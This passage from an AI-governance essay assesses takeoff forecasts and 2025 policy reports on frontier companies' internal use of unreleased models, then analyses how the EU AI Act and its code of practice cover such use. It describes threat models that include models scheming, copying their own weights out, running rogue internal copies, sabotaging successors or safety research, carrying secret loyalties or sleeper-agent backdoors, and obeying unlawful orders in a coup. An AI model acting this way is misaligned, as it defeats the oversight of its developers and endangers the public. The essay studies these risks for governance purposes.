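This estimate is weak because companies also had far more computing power for experiments by the end of those four years. If that computing power had also grown tenfold and accounted for half the progress, counting only the researchers' contribution would lower r to 1, the borderline. Only that contribution matters in an explosion driven purely by software, because the supply of chips stays fixed. Eth and Davidson answered that better algorithms let experiments need less computing power, and that developers might improve existing models without retraining them from scratch.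 The first answer holds only to the extent that small experiments predict what happens in large models.

Aschenbrenner argued that his conclusion does not require r above 1. In his view, replacing hundreds of researchers with 100 million automated ones would give a single enormous boost, which could produce a lot of progress before diminishing returns set in. This is a strong reply to the view that automation would make no difference, but much weaker support for any particular figure.

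In August 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated about a 60 per cent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of overall AI progress into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. Aschenbrenner's decade of algorithmic progress equals about five years of overall progress, because algorithms drive only about half of the total.

Forethought also published *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), in which Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described how a few people could use advanced AI to seize power. A head of state or chief executive could use AI systems that obey unlawful orders to replace staff who might refuse them. Someone inside a company could give its models a secret loyalty, which the models could pass on to the successors they build. The three also warned, as Stix and colleagues did that month, that a small group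 could keep the most capable models to itself.

They proposed that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, inspect them for hidden loyalties and share powerful capabilities among several independent parties. These checks, too, would have to begin well before release. The danger is still hypothetical. It depends on AI that can do the work of soldiers, officials or hackers, but it could arise even if progress were much slower than OpenBrain's.

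### The slowest step

*AI 2027* assigns fairly precise multipliers. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the reasoning behind them in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario. They first estimated how long people alone would take to get from one milestone to the next, and then how much AI would shorten that time.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate was that people would need 19 years to get from an AI that matches the best human researcher to one that is vastly better. They estimated that AI would speed up the research 25-fold at the start of this step and 250-fold at the end. The work would take nine months at the first rate and four weeks at the second, and their simulation, in which the rate rises along the way, gave about four months. For the next step, to superintelligence, their median was 95 years of human work, with an 80 per cent range from 2.4 years to a million. The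 width of that range suggests they had little idea of the answer, and in December 2025 they added a note that the forecast relied substantially on intuition.

The earlier step, where AI automates only the coding, matters more for the present. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that coding would become about 100 times faster and research as a whole only five times faster, because people would still be choosing experiments and waiting for results. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows what this requires. If coding takes up a share p of research time and becomes s times faster, then:

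overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes coding 100 times faster (s = 100), research as a whole goes only about twice as fast if coding took half of the original time, and nearly five times as fast if it took four-fifths. For a fiftyfold speed-up, the steps that AI does not accelerate could make up at most 2 per cent of the original time, however fast everything else became.

The critical essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* takes its title from this rule. Defenders of the scenario can reply that its later milestones require AI to beat people at every part of research, including whichever part would have been the bottleneck. Better judgement can also reduce the number of experiments a company needs, so the time spent waiting for experiments is not fixed. Kokotajlo and Lifland similarly argued that cheap, fast coders would let a company move its chips to whichever project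 was most promising. But they wrote that they did not know the overall speed-up and were offering a best guess.

In July 2025 METR published the first good measurement of how AI tools affected programmers' speed, and it went against the forecasts. In a randomised trial, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer over their tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. The trial covered 16 people working on software they knew well, so it is weak evidence about research at an AI company and no evidence about later models. The AI Futures Project nevertheless conceded that its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025 had been too high. It thought that by late 2025 the real speed-up had reached roughly the level it had assumed for the start of that year.

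### The forecasts in 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland revised their dates several times. In the original forecast, 2027 was their single most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later. In May 2025 Lifland responded to criticism with changes that lengthened his timeline "noticeably but not greatly", according to the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*. Another revision in July pushed the median back by a year and a half. In December they replaced the whole model with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. A large part of the change came from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated, which critics had criticized as too high.

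The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. Averaging the individual predictions gave a higher figure, 75 per cent, but seven of the fifteen were about computing power, so the project preferred to average by category.

If progress continued at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the events it places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The forecasters moved these dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing and staff. Most of the descriptive predictions had held up, as *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* also reports, but AI was helping much more with coding than with the rest of research. The forecasters graded their own predictions, but they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet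 for others to check.

AI 2027 also put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The actual lead among the top American companies appeared to be closer to zero to two months. That weakens the picture of one company pulling far ahead in secret, which Robin Hanson had disputed in his arguments with Yudkowsky. A gap between internal and public models can still exist, since several companies can each be using something better than they sell. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos in 2026, well before OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 in the scenario.

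The dates have since moved closer again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. They define the milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Their forecasts shortened slightly more in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published around the middle of the year. Kokotajlo's date is now a little over a year later than the story's March 2027, though the milestones are not identical. A legislature could not base a deadline on a median that moves by more than a year within a few months.

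*Situational Awareness* has no comparable series of revisions by its author. An outside assessment, *Situational Awareness a Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), judged three of its major predictions to be on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The clearly wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade.

### Readers in government

JD Vance, the US vice-president, is the scenario's best-documented reader in government. In a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, he said he had read the paper by Kokotajlo, an earlier guest. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China would continue anyway. In the scenario, OpenBrain's executives give much the same reason for continuing to use Agent-4. Vance did not cite the scenario as a reason for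 oversight of internal models.

*Situational Awareness* also had readers with political connections. Ivanka Trump, a White House adviser in her father's first term, recommended it on social media in September 2024. She held no office by then, and her recommendation does not show that it affected policy.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, wrote its own AI scenarios for policymakers. CFG said it had gathered informal feedback from existing projects, including *AI 2027*, but this does not show that it adopted that project's forecast. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the government-backed International AI Safety Report, recommended reading *AI 2027* in an endorsement on the scenario's website.

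SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice do not mention *Situational Awareness*, *AI 2027* or Forethought's papers. This is weak evidence that the drafters had not read them, because legal texts rarely cite research. Within nine months of *AI 2027*'s publication, the EU's code appeared and the governors of California and New York signed their bills. New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act in 2026. This timing is weak evidence that the scenario influenced them, because legislators in both states had been working on frontier AI bills before it came out.

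## The first policy reports on internal deployment, January to September 2025

In 2025 three research groups wrote for policymakers about existing companies, rather than the future ones that forecasters described in 2024 and 2025. METR published a short post, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, on 17 January. Apollo Research published the much longer *AI Behind Closed Doors* in April. Acharya and Delaney treated unreleased models mainly as a security problem in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank.

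### METR's case for earlier checks

METR was criticising a focus on pre-release testing that it had helped to establish. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks had this focus, and so did outside evaluators, including Apollo, Britain's AI Security Institute and METR itself. METR thought this would make sense if most of the danger came from malicious customers or mass adoption. But a company can also endanger the public by using a model internally, or simply by possessing it.

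The post applied this argument to theft, misuse by staff, and AI agents with goals of their own. A thief might use stolen algorithmic secrets to train a new model, so guarding the weights is not enough. METR's concern about misuse was partly about legitimacy, since society probably does not want a few employees deciding in secret how to use an extremely powerful system. AI agents might sabotage research, copy their weights to outside computers, or gather human supporters by persuasion or coercion. METR added that an agent could start doing this during training. In that case, even testing the sample model on the first day of staff use could be too late.

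METR therefore wanted companies to look for dangerous capabilities earlier, before wide internal use at the latest. Ideally, they would forecast what a model will be able to do and not build it if their protections would be inadequate. As an example, METR cited work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who used the test scores of many existing models to predict how larger ones would perform. That method works best for abilities that researchers already know how to score. It is harder to predict whether a model will deceive its developer, and Apollo's researchers have reported that their tests for precursors of scheming were of limited use in predicting results on their fuller tests.

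METR also asked companies to secure their existing model weights before training more powerful models, and to monitor what staff and AI agents did with internal models. Part of this is "AI control", a set of methods meant to stop a model from doing serious damage even if it tries to.

Under METR's remaining proposal, companies would publish how they decide whether to build a larger model, which dangerous capabilities they have found, and how they limit the risks of internal use. Independent experts would examine these measures, and stronger protection for whistleblowers would make broken promises easier to discover. METR did not ask companies to publish everything. It compared a dangerous capability to a newly discovered software flaw, which a responsible researcher discloses without immediately alerting attackers. It also conceded that secrecy gives an unreleased model some protection.

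METR also thought the public had an interest in knowing what internal models can do, even if nobody steals or misuses them. Its example was an image generator without the usual restrictions, which can produce extremely realistic photographs. People who know that such a model exists are harder to fool because they can be suspicious of a striking picture.

The post is only a few pages long. Later training may change the result of an early test, but METR did not specify how often a company should repeat it. METR also did not specify how many employees make internal use "wide", or what should happen to a company that ignores the advice.

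### Why a company might not sell its best model

Stix and colleagues argued that once AI systems are good at AI research, companies could have reason to keep their best models private instead of selling them, as companies usually do with their best products. A company could use such a model in-house to build a better one, without giving competitors the same help. Because each model contributes to the next, a small head start can grow, and the incentive to keep the best model private grows with it.

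Acharya and Delaney made a similar argument in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, an essay published by AI Frontiers on 28 August 2025, citing examples from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI had released GPT-5 that month but was holding back another model that had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Google was generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI, and its engineers had an internal coding assistant trained on the company's own data.

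In these examples, companies held models back, but not always for the reason the argument requires. OpenAI might have delayed its mathematics model because it was expensive to run or unfinished. Google's assistant was useful to Google's engineers because it was tailored to Google's code, so it would be a poor product for anyone else.

Companies also have a strong incentive to release their models. Chips are expensive, and most companies pay for them with money from customers or from investors who expect customers. If two companies have models of similar quality and only one releases its model, the other loses sales. So the argument for permanent secrecy seems weak, except for a company with a large lead or very patient investors. The argument for delay is much better, because a company that keeps a model private for four months, as with the sample model, gives up only four months of sales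 and can spend that time building a successor.

### What "deploy" already meant

Companies might use their best models in private, so it mattered whether existing law covered that use. Apollo's review of more than twenty legal texts found that "deploy" could often be read to include a company's own use of its models.

Colorado's 2024 AI law, for example, defined "deploy" as "to use" a high-risk AI system and did not require the user to be a customer. A company that uses its own system therefore seems to count as deploying it.

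Despite the broad verb, Colorado's law was narrow in effect, because its "high-risk" systems were those that make, or heavily influence, important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. A model that writes training code does neither. If the sample model's developer had also used it to screen job applicants, the law could have covered that use but not the four months of AI research.

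The finding is useful mainly against the claim that regulating internal use would be completely new. Lawmakers had already written duties for people who merely use AI, and a regulator could try to apply some of them to developers. The finding is much weaker evidence that these laws offered protection in 2025. A company facing a penalty would argue for the narrow reading, and Stix and colleagues were offering a possible interpretation of the text, not reporting a court ruling. California and New York later left less room for that argument by naming internal use separately. Apollo Research returned to the question for European law, which is worded differently, in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025).

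### Pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides

Stix and colleagues also looked for industries in which regulators do not wait for a sale. They chose biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides.

American law is strictest about biological agents. A laboratory must register with the federal government before it may hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, even if it will never sell them. The government checks the background of anyone who will have access, and the laboratory must have a security plan and name an official responsible for compliance. These duties depend on possession, as they would for AI models under METR's argument about stolen weights.

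A manufacturer of a new chemical generally has to notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before production starts, so the agency can assess and restrict it. The developer of a new pesticide generally needs a permit before testing it outdoors on more than ten acres. In both cases the government learns about the product before it goes on sale.

These laws suggest that duties before sale are a normal part of safety law. It is less clear that they support strict rules for internal AI, because they also make exceptions for research. Chemical companies can usually make small quantities for research without giving the 90 days' notice, if they follow certain precautions. Small pesticide trials usually need no permit. An AI company could fairly argue that its researchers' use of a new model is equivalent to making a small batch of a chemical in the laboratory.

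The best reply is that scale matters in those exemptions, and internal use of AI can be very large. A few researchers trying out the sample model for a week looks like a small batch, but thousands of copies rewriting the company's training code for four months does not. However, while regulators can measure kilograms and acres, there is no agreed unit for how much internal use of a model is dangerous. A model's hazards are also far less well understood than those of anthrax.

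### Apollo's five recommendations

The report's proposals respond to the two scenarios that worried Apollo most, a misaligned system that gains influence by automating AI research and a small group that gathers power behind closed doors. In outline, Stix and colleagues recommended that:

1. Developers extend their safety frameworks to internal use, testing systems for scheming and keeping controls in place in case the tests miss it.
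2. Developers set rules on which employees may use an internal system, for which purposes and with which safeguards.
3. Developers create oversight inside the company, so that the people who want to use a system are not the only ones deciding whether it is safe to use.
4. Developers share selected information about internal deployment with selected outsiders, especially governments.
5. Developers and governments plan together for emergencies that an internal system might cause.

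The sample model would be tested before the four months begin. The company would decide which researchers may use a version that never refuses, and whether any copy may edit training code without a person's approval. People outside the research team would review those decisions. A government would know that the model existed and was doing AI research, and would have some idea of what to do if the company lost control of it.

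The testing and control measures fit the first scenario well. They assume that the company's leaders want to catch a scheming system, and most leaders presumably would. In a power grab, the leaders may be the problem. They can write the access rules to suit themselves, and a board they appoint may be slow to oppose them. Apollo's fourth recommendation matters most here because it gives someone outside the company a chance to notice. But a group planning to misuse a model would have a strong reason to leave its plans out of its report to the government, unless the government could check the report.

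Apollo also had an interest in the outcome, since it tests AI systems for scheming and recommended more of that testing. This is a reason to want other evaluators' views on how useful the tests are. It doesn't make the recommendation wrong, and an organisation that runs such tests is likely to know what they can find. METR's position was a little different, because it argued that companies and governments relied too much on a kind of test it was known for.

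### The security case

Acharya and Delaney first argued that an internal model could be much better at AI research, cybersecurity or biotechnology than any model on sale, which would make it valuable to others as well as its owner. They expected sophisticated attackers, including states, to try to steal, misuse and sabotage such models, and thought the industry's current security was probably insufficient.

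The report also describes harms that models might cause without any attacker. In "internal rogue deployment", an AI runs unauthorised copies of itself on the company's servers. In "self-exfiltration", it gets its code out of the company, and in "successor sabotage", it corrupts the development of future models. These risks overlap heavily with Apollo's first scenario. Apollo also treated the power of the company's leadership as a danger in its own right, but IAPS's summary of the report barely covers it.

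The essay in AI Frontiers names China and Russia as states that have identified AI as critical to their competitiveness. Training a leading model costs nearly $1 billion, and American export controls limit access to the chips, so stealing a model could be more attractive than training one. A thief who waits for the public release gets a model that others are about to overtake. Covino and Delaney, in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, cited expert estimates that Chinese AI was seven to ten months behind American AI. If that gap is measured between released models, someone who copied the sample model on the first day of staff use would close the gap and have the model four months before the company's customers did.

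Acharya and Delaney used a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation, to describe how well companies protect themselves. Level 1 should stop amateur hackers, while level 5 should stop the world's most capable attackers and includes measures comparable to those that guard nuclear weapons. Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with level 2. Acharya and Delaney did not try to place the other companies on the scale.

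The essay cited three incidents as evidence that a breach was realistic. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models. In January 2025 security researchers found a way into the databases of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. That July a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. As Acharya and Delaney describe these incidents, nobody copied the weights of an unreleased model. The incidents show that companies make ordinary security mistakes, so it is reasonable, though not certain, to infer that a capable state could do much more.

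A saboteur would use similar access to change a model instead of copying it. Acharya and Delaney cited a 2023 study in which researchers manipulated a model's output by adding as few as 100 poisoned examples to its training data. In 2024 other researchers built "sleeper agents", models that passed safety tests and then misbehaved when given a particular trigger. Researchers produced both results deliberately in experiments, but the results lend some support to the worry about backdoors that pass from one model to the next.

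Acharya and Delaney gave several reasons to doubt that companies would pay for good security without prompting, even though it is in their own interest to prevent all this. Level 5 protection would cost more than any single company could easily bear, and isolating computers from outside networks slows research. Some of the work, such as fixing flaws in free software that everyone uses, benefits competitors as much as the company that does it. Security also takes a long time to build, and a company that starts after its first serious breach may already have lost what it was trying to protect.

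They wanted the AI industry to learn from security in nuclear and biological research, and the US government to see more of what companies have in-house. Under the essay's proposals, the government would require companies to report on their most capable internal models, how they use them and how they secure them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models before release, would start its voluntary evaluations earlier in development. Intelligence agencies would warn companies about attackers' methods and stage mock attacks, and some employees might need security clearances. IAPS called its interventions "lightweight", which is fair for sharing intelligence but less so for level 5 security or compulsory clearances.

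Acharya and Delaney made one suggestion that runs counter to those of METR and Apollo. They saw the months before release as an "adaptation buffer", during which companies could give an internal model to cybersecurity firms to find and repair weaknesses before criminals had anything comparable. A longer buffer would help these defenders, but it would also leave more time for someone to steal the model or for a scheming model to do damage inside the company. The proposal makes most sense if companies secure the model first.

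### Who should act, and what outsiders should learn

The groups agreed that release is too late to begin, but they wanted to bring in different people.

| | METR | Stix and colleagues | Acharya and Delaney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Harm that a test before release cannot prevent | Loss of control and secret concentration of power | Theft, misuse, sabotage and rogue AI |
| Who should act | AI companies | Mainly AI companies, with governments on emergencies | Companies, academia and the US government |
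| Who should learn more | The public and independent experts | Selected outsiders, especially governments | The US government |

METR had the widest audience in mind because it thought people on whom a company imposes a risk deserve to know what the company is doing about it. Acharya and Delaney were more concerned that information would help rivals and foreign states, so they wanted the government to know more, but not necessarily everyone else. Apollo's selective disclosure is between these positions but closer to Acharya and Delaney's.

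Journalists, academics and competitors can check a public statement, but companies will make it vague if the details might help an attacker. A confidential report can be specific, but its value depends on whether the officials who receive it understand it and have the power to respond. California's internal-use summaries are confidential. They resemble Apollo's proposal, but Apollo may not have been the source, because confidential reporting to a regulator is common in many industries.

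### Little evidence, and advice mostly for companies

None of these groups had much public information about how companies used their unreleased models. The International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025 by experts from many countries, said that "very little is publicly known" about this. Stix and colleagues quoted that remark and acknowledged that their own work had the same limitation. Much of their case therefore rests on reasoning about incentives, experiments in contrived situations, and comparisons with other industries.

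The companies held the missing evidence, so waiting for it before recommending anything would have let them decide when the discussion could start. This is a convincing argument for disclosure, but it gives little support to more restrictive measures, such as a ban on some internal uses, because companies could be acting safely even if outsiders don't know what they are doing. On this view, METR's call for transparency and Apollo's fourth recommendation had the firmest support in 2025, and the detailed scenarios had the least. By April 2026 there was more to report about, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) focused on what a disclosure should contain rather than whether to disclose.

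Another complaint is that the reports gave legislators little they could use. Nearly all of METR's recommendations are things that "labs should" do. Apollo's five are also mostly for companies, and none is a draft clause with a threshold, a deadline and a penalty. Starting with companies makes sense because they know which models they are running and can change their practices within weeks, while a legislature may need years. A company that has tried a safeguard can also tell lawmakers whether it works. But voluntary advice has the least effect on the company that most needs it, and if Apollo is right about incentives, the pressure to ignore such advice will grow.

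The complaint applies less to Acharya and Delaney, who asked the government to require disclosures. They also argued that industry would benefit if rules were in place before a disaster. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, public opposition and strict regulation held back nuclear power in the United States, and construction of new plants did not resume until 2013. Acharya and Delaney thought an AI disaster might provoke a similar reaction, and proposed standards that start light and tighten as models become more capable. Lawmakers do tend to act quickly and broadly after an accident, which supports the point about timing, though historians of nuclear power could object that high costs and weak demand for electricity also stopped many plants.

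### Briefings to officials

Apollo Research left the fullest record of contact with governments. Its *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts* lists internal deployment among the subjects on which Apollo gave briefings and advice. It also lists whom Apollo had met over the preceding months, including the EU's AI Office, CAISI, AI institutes in Britain, France and South Korea, officers from American intelligence agencies, staff of three congressional committees, and members of both houses of the British Parliament.

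Apollo did not say who heard about which subject. Some people may have heard only about its tests for scheming, or about how governments should buy AI. An undated earlier version, Apollo Research's *An Overview Of Our Current Governance Efforts*, says that Apollo was still sharing *AI Behind Closed Doors* with governments. So officials probably received the report, but that version does not record which officials did or what they thought of it.

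Apollo also wrote in the earlier version that its work on testing for dangerous capabilities had informed its input into the EU's code of practice and several American bills. It listed the report on internal deployment under a separate heading and made no such claim for it.

Stix presented the argument to a wider public in a *Time* article written with Yoshua Bengio. METR's post and IAPS's summary mention no meetings with officials. That omission is unsurprising in texts of that kind and is little evidence of whether any meetings took place.

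The essay by Acharya and Delaney appeared seven weeks after the EU's code, so it cannot have shaped the text. METR's post and Apollo's report came out early enough for the drafters in Brussels and Sacramento to have read them. Apollo's list of meetings includes the EU office responsible for the code but nobody from the California or New York legislatures. The list gives only examples, so Apollo may have met people from those legislatures too.

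## Internal use in the EU AI Act and the code of practice, 2024 to 2026

The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024, seven months before METR's post on unreleased models and ten months before Apollo Research's report. The Act does not explicitly state whether it covers a model used only by its developer's staff. Lawyers still disagree about the answer, which they have to infer from the Act's definitions, research exemptions and one recital.

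### Why models and systems have different triggers

The AI Act's rules for models were a late addition. Uuk (2026) recounts in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the European Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI by its use. For example, it would have imposed strict duties on software that screens job applicants but not on spam filters. In a public consultation that August, the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit for which Uuk writes, was among those who warned that this left out general-purpose AI, which can serve thousands of uses. The European Parliament proposed separate rules for such models in June 2023, and negotiators agreed on a version that December.

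The *EU AI Act* (2024) applies to AI systems when they are placed on the market or put into service, but to general-purpose models only when they are placed on the market. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", while placing a model on the market means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays.

A research agent that a company builds for its own staff in Dublin fits the EU AI Act's wording on AI systems quite well. The European Commission's service desk for the Act says that an AI agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system because it usually has an interface.

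But the Act places few requirements on most systems. The heaviest apply to high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, which the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* sets out. AI research is not among them. If the sample model's developer also used it to rank job applicants, that use would face strict duties from December 2027, but using it to rewrite training code for four months would not.

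The duties that matter for automated research fall on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate their models, limit the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the sample model's took at least ten times as many. Whether the duties cover a model that staff use in-house therefore depends in practice on when it counts as placed on the market.

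### The research exemptions

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a developer built and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from Apollo Research, argues that this exemption usually does not cover internal use for AI research, because the developer must have built the model solely for science. On this reading, the sample model's four months of AI research do not qualify, because its developer intends to sell the model.

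Pistillo also relies on recital 25, which separates scientific research from "product-oriented" research and exempts the second kind only until deployment. The Act defines neither term, so he borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research develops a product or scales up its manufacture, and can use a pilot plant or a whole factory.

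Applied to AI, the test is based on the scale and purpose of the work. Training a small model to be deceptive in order to study deception would be scientific, as would much of the work on how models compute their answers. Finding ways to make training chips run more efficiently would be product-oriented.

The comparison is useful but imperfect, and Pistillo points out several of the problems himself. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous and makes no product, so scale is a poor guide to what counts as research. Purpose is unreliable too, because a general discovery about learning may end up in a later commercial model. The EU's data protection regulation describes scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work, and a company could ask a court to read the AI Act the same way. That argument would be strongest for a model built only to automate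 AI research and never sold.

Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Pistillo reads it as exempting work done on a model, but not work done by the model. On that reading, the exemption covers the weeks in which engineers adjust the sample model before anyone relies on it, and ends once researchers use the model to work on the company's training code.

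The definition of a general-purpose model makes it harder to argue that the Act covers internal use. Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and the staff use the sample model for research. Recital 97 states the exclusion more narrowly, covering only models used for the "sole purpose" of such activities. If the company's lawyers also used the model to draft contracts, the recital's exclusion would no longer apply, but the article's still might.

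### Recital 97

Recital 97 comes closest to addressing a company's use of its own model. It treats a model as placed on the market once its provider puts a system containing it into service, with an exception for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

That exception probably does not apply to the sample model, even though it seems to fit. The recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, makes the absence of systemic risk a third condition for the exception. A company could use the exception for a modest model that sorts invoices, but a model trained with over 10^26 operations is presumed to have systemic risk and so not to qualify, even if it is used only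 internally.

### How automated research entered the code

The Act left the details for the most capable models to a code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. Independent experts wrote the code, and nearly a thousand stakeholders took part, according to Uuk. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

Automated AI research appeared in the European texts before the policy reports of 2025. Recital 110 of the Act listed models "training other models" among the risks to consider. The first draft of the code, in November 2024, listed the automated use of models for AI research as a separate systemic risk, alongside loss of control. METR's post came out two months after the draft and Apollo's report five months after it, so neither could have put the subject on the EU's agenda.

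By the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters had moved automated research under loss of control, one of four risks that every signatory would have to assess. The other three were weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The final code, published on 10 July 2025, kept all four. As Pistillo notes, it also lists "capabilities to automate AI research and development" among the sources of systemic risk. It treats a model's ability to create or improve other models on its own as one way people could lose control.

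If automated research had remained a separate risk, signatories would have had to consider the faster pace of progress even if every model behaved perfectly. Now that it falls under loss of control, a company that keeps its automated researchers under control could conclude that the risk is acceptable. Stix and colleagues worried about a secret lead in which a few executives control the best models, but this scenario fits none of the four risks well. Signatories must still look for other systemic risks, though they have more discretion there.

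The code's final text also addresses internal use more directly than the Act does. Its glossary defines "use" as "use of the model by the Signatory or other actors", which covers use by employees as well as customers.

Yoshua Bengio, who wrote the *Time* article on internal deployment with Apollo's Charlotte Stix, also chaired the code's working group on technical ways to reduce systemic risk. He knew the argument while the code was being drafted. This does not show that Apollo's report led him or anyone else to write any clause, and he had worried about loss of control for years before the report.

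The record of consultation responses adds little. Apollo Research linked its own contribution to its work on testing for dangerous capabilities, but not to its report on internal deployment.

Developers' best-known objections came after the code was published, too late to change the text. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went far beyond the Act. Meta still has to comply with the Act and needs another way to show that it does. Google signed, but warned that some requirements could expose trade secrets. Neither company singled out internal use, but Google's concern applies to it, because a description of how a company uses its current model to build the next one is commercially sensitive.

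### What a signatory has to do

A signatory first writes a safety framework and then has to assess systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle". According to *Generally Speaking* (2025), a guide by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the Commission considers that lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run. Assessment of the sample model therefore starts before any employee can use it.

Measure 4.2 affects internal use most directly. A signatory may proceed with a model's development, sale or use only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. Because "use" includes the company's own use, a signatory that finds the risks unacceptable should withhold the model from its research staff as well as the public. This is close to what METR and Apollo had asked for.

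The weakness is that Measure 4.1 lets each signatory decide what is acceptable by setting its own risk tiers and criteria. Kwon and Casper point out that a developer could describe its offices as a lower-risk setting and apply lighter safeguards there. A signatory that did so would have to defend the choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. This restrains signatories somewhat, but only if the office knows about the model.

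The office gets most of its information from the model report, a detailed account of one model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. The signatory must submit this report when it places the model on the market. Measure 7.1 requires the report to describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". The company must also list the versions on sale or in use and explain how their risks and safeguards differ. That should reveal any "helpful-only" version, which never refuses requests from the company's researchers.

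Under Measure 7.3, the signatory also outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including any work by other AI models. If an unreleased model were doing much of that work, an honest answer would almost certainly have to mention it.

How much the AI Office learns depends on how fully companies answer. Charnock and colleagues object that the code does not specify what information about internal deployments a developer should disclose. A company could say its staff use the model "for coding and evaluation" without revealing whether a person reviews the model's changes or how long it works unsupervised.

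Signatories have to update the report when a model's capabilities change materially, such as when it gains access to new tools or more computing power. This suits internal models better than a fixed annual review would. But the company judges what is material, and a model that gains small permissions gradually may never seem to have changed enough to require an update.

Signatories to the code of practice must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, which includes a model copying its own weights out of the company, and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. Kwon and Casper read these duties as applying even if the company never releases the model.

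The Act defines a serious incident as one that causes actual harm, such as a death, damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. If an AI agent sabotages a safety experiment but does no damage outside the company, the sabotage may not qualify, although Cotra's scenario and *AI 2027* suggest that this is what people would most need to be warned about. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

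### Models that are never released

The argument over scope largely doesn't arise for a model that a company plans to release, because the code's opening recitals call for signatories to assess risks during development, before the model reaches the market. It is much harder to tell whether a model that the company intends to keep for itself is in scope.

The argument that the Act covers internal use relies on recital 97. To be useful for research, a model needs access to code, computers and other tools, and connecting it to them makes it part of an AI system. Giving that system to staff puts it into service for the company's own use. Under the recital, the model in that system then counts as placed on the market, so the Act's duties for models apply.

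Pistillo finds this more persuasive than the shorter argument that in-house use is itself a supply "in the course of a commercial activity". That argument would leave hardly any difference between placing on the market and putting into service, which the Act defines separately.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this reading some support. Their examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others or that affect the rights of people in the Union. A company could argue that its research agent serves no customer, but the Commission could reply that a model which writes the training code for the next commercial model is essential to that product. This reply seems stronger for an agent that writes most of the code than for one that only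 edits comments.

The Act's purpose is also an argument for covering internal general-purpose models. If they were excluded, the Act would cover an in-house system built on a weak, specialised model but not one built on the strongest model in the world, which legislators are unlikely to have wanted. Andrš, who also leans towards coverage, took up the question in September 2026 because an internal-only research model had played the largest confirmed part in the Hugging Face incident.

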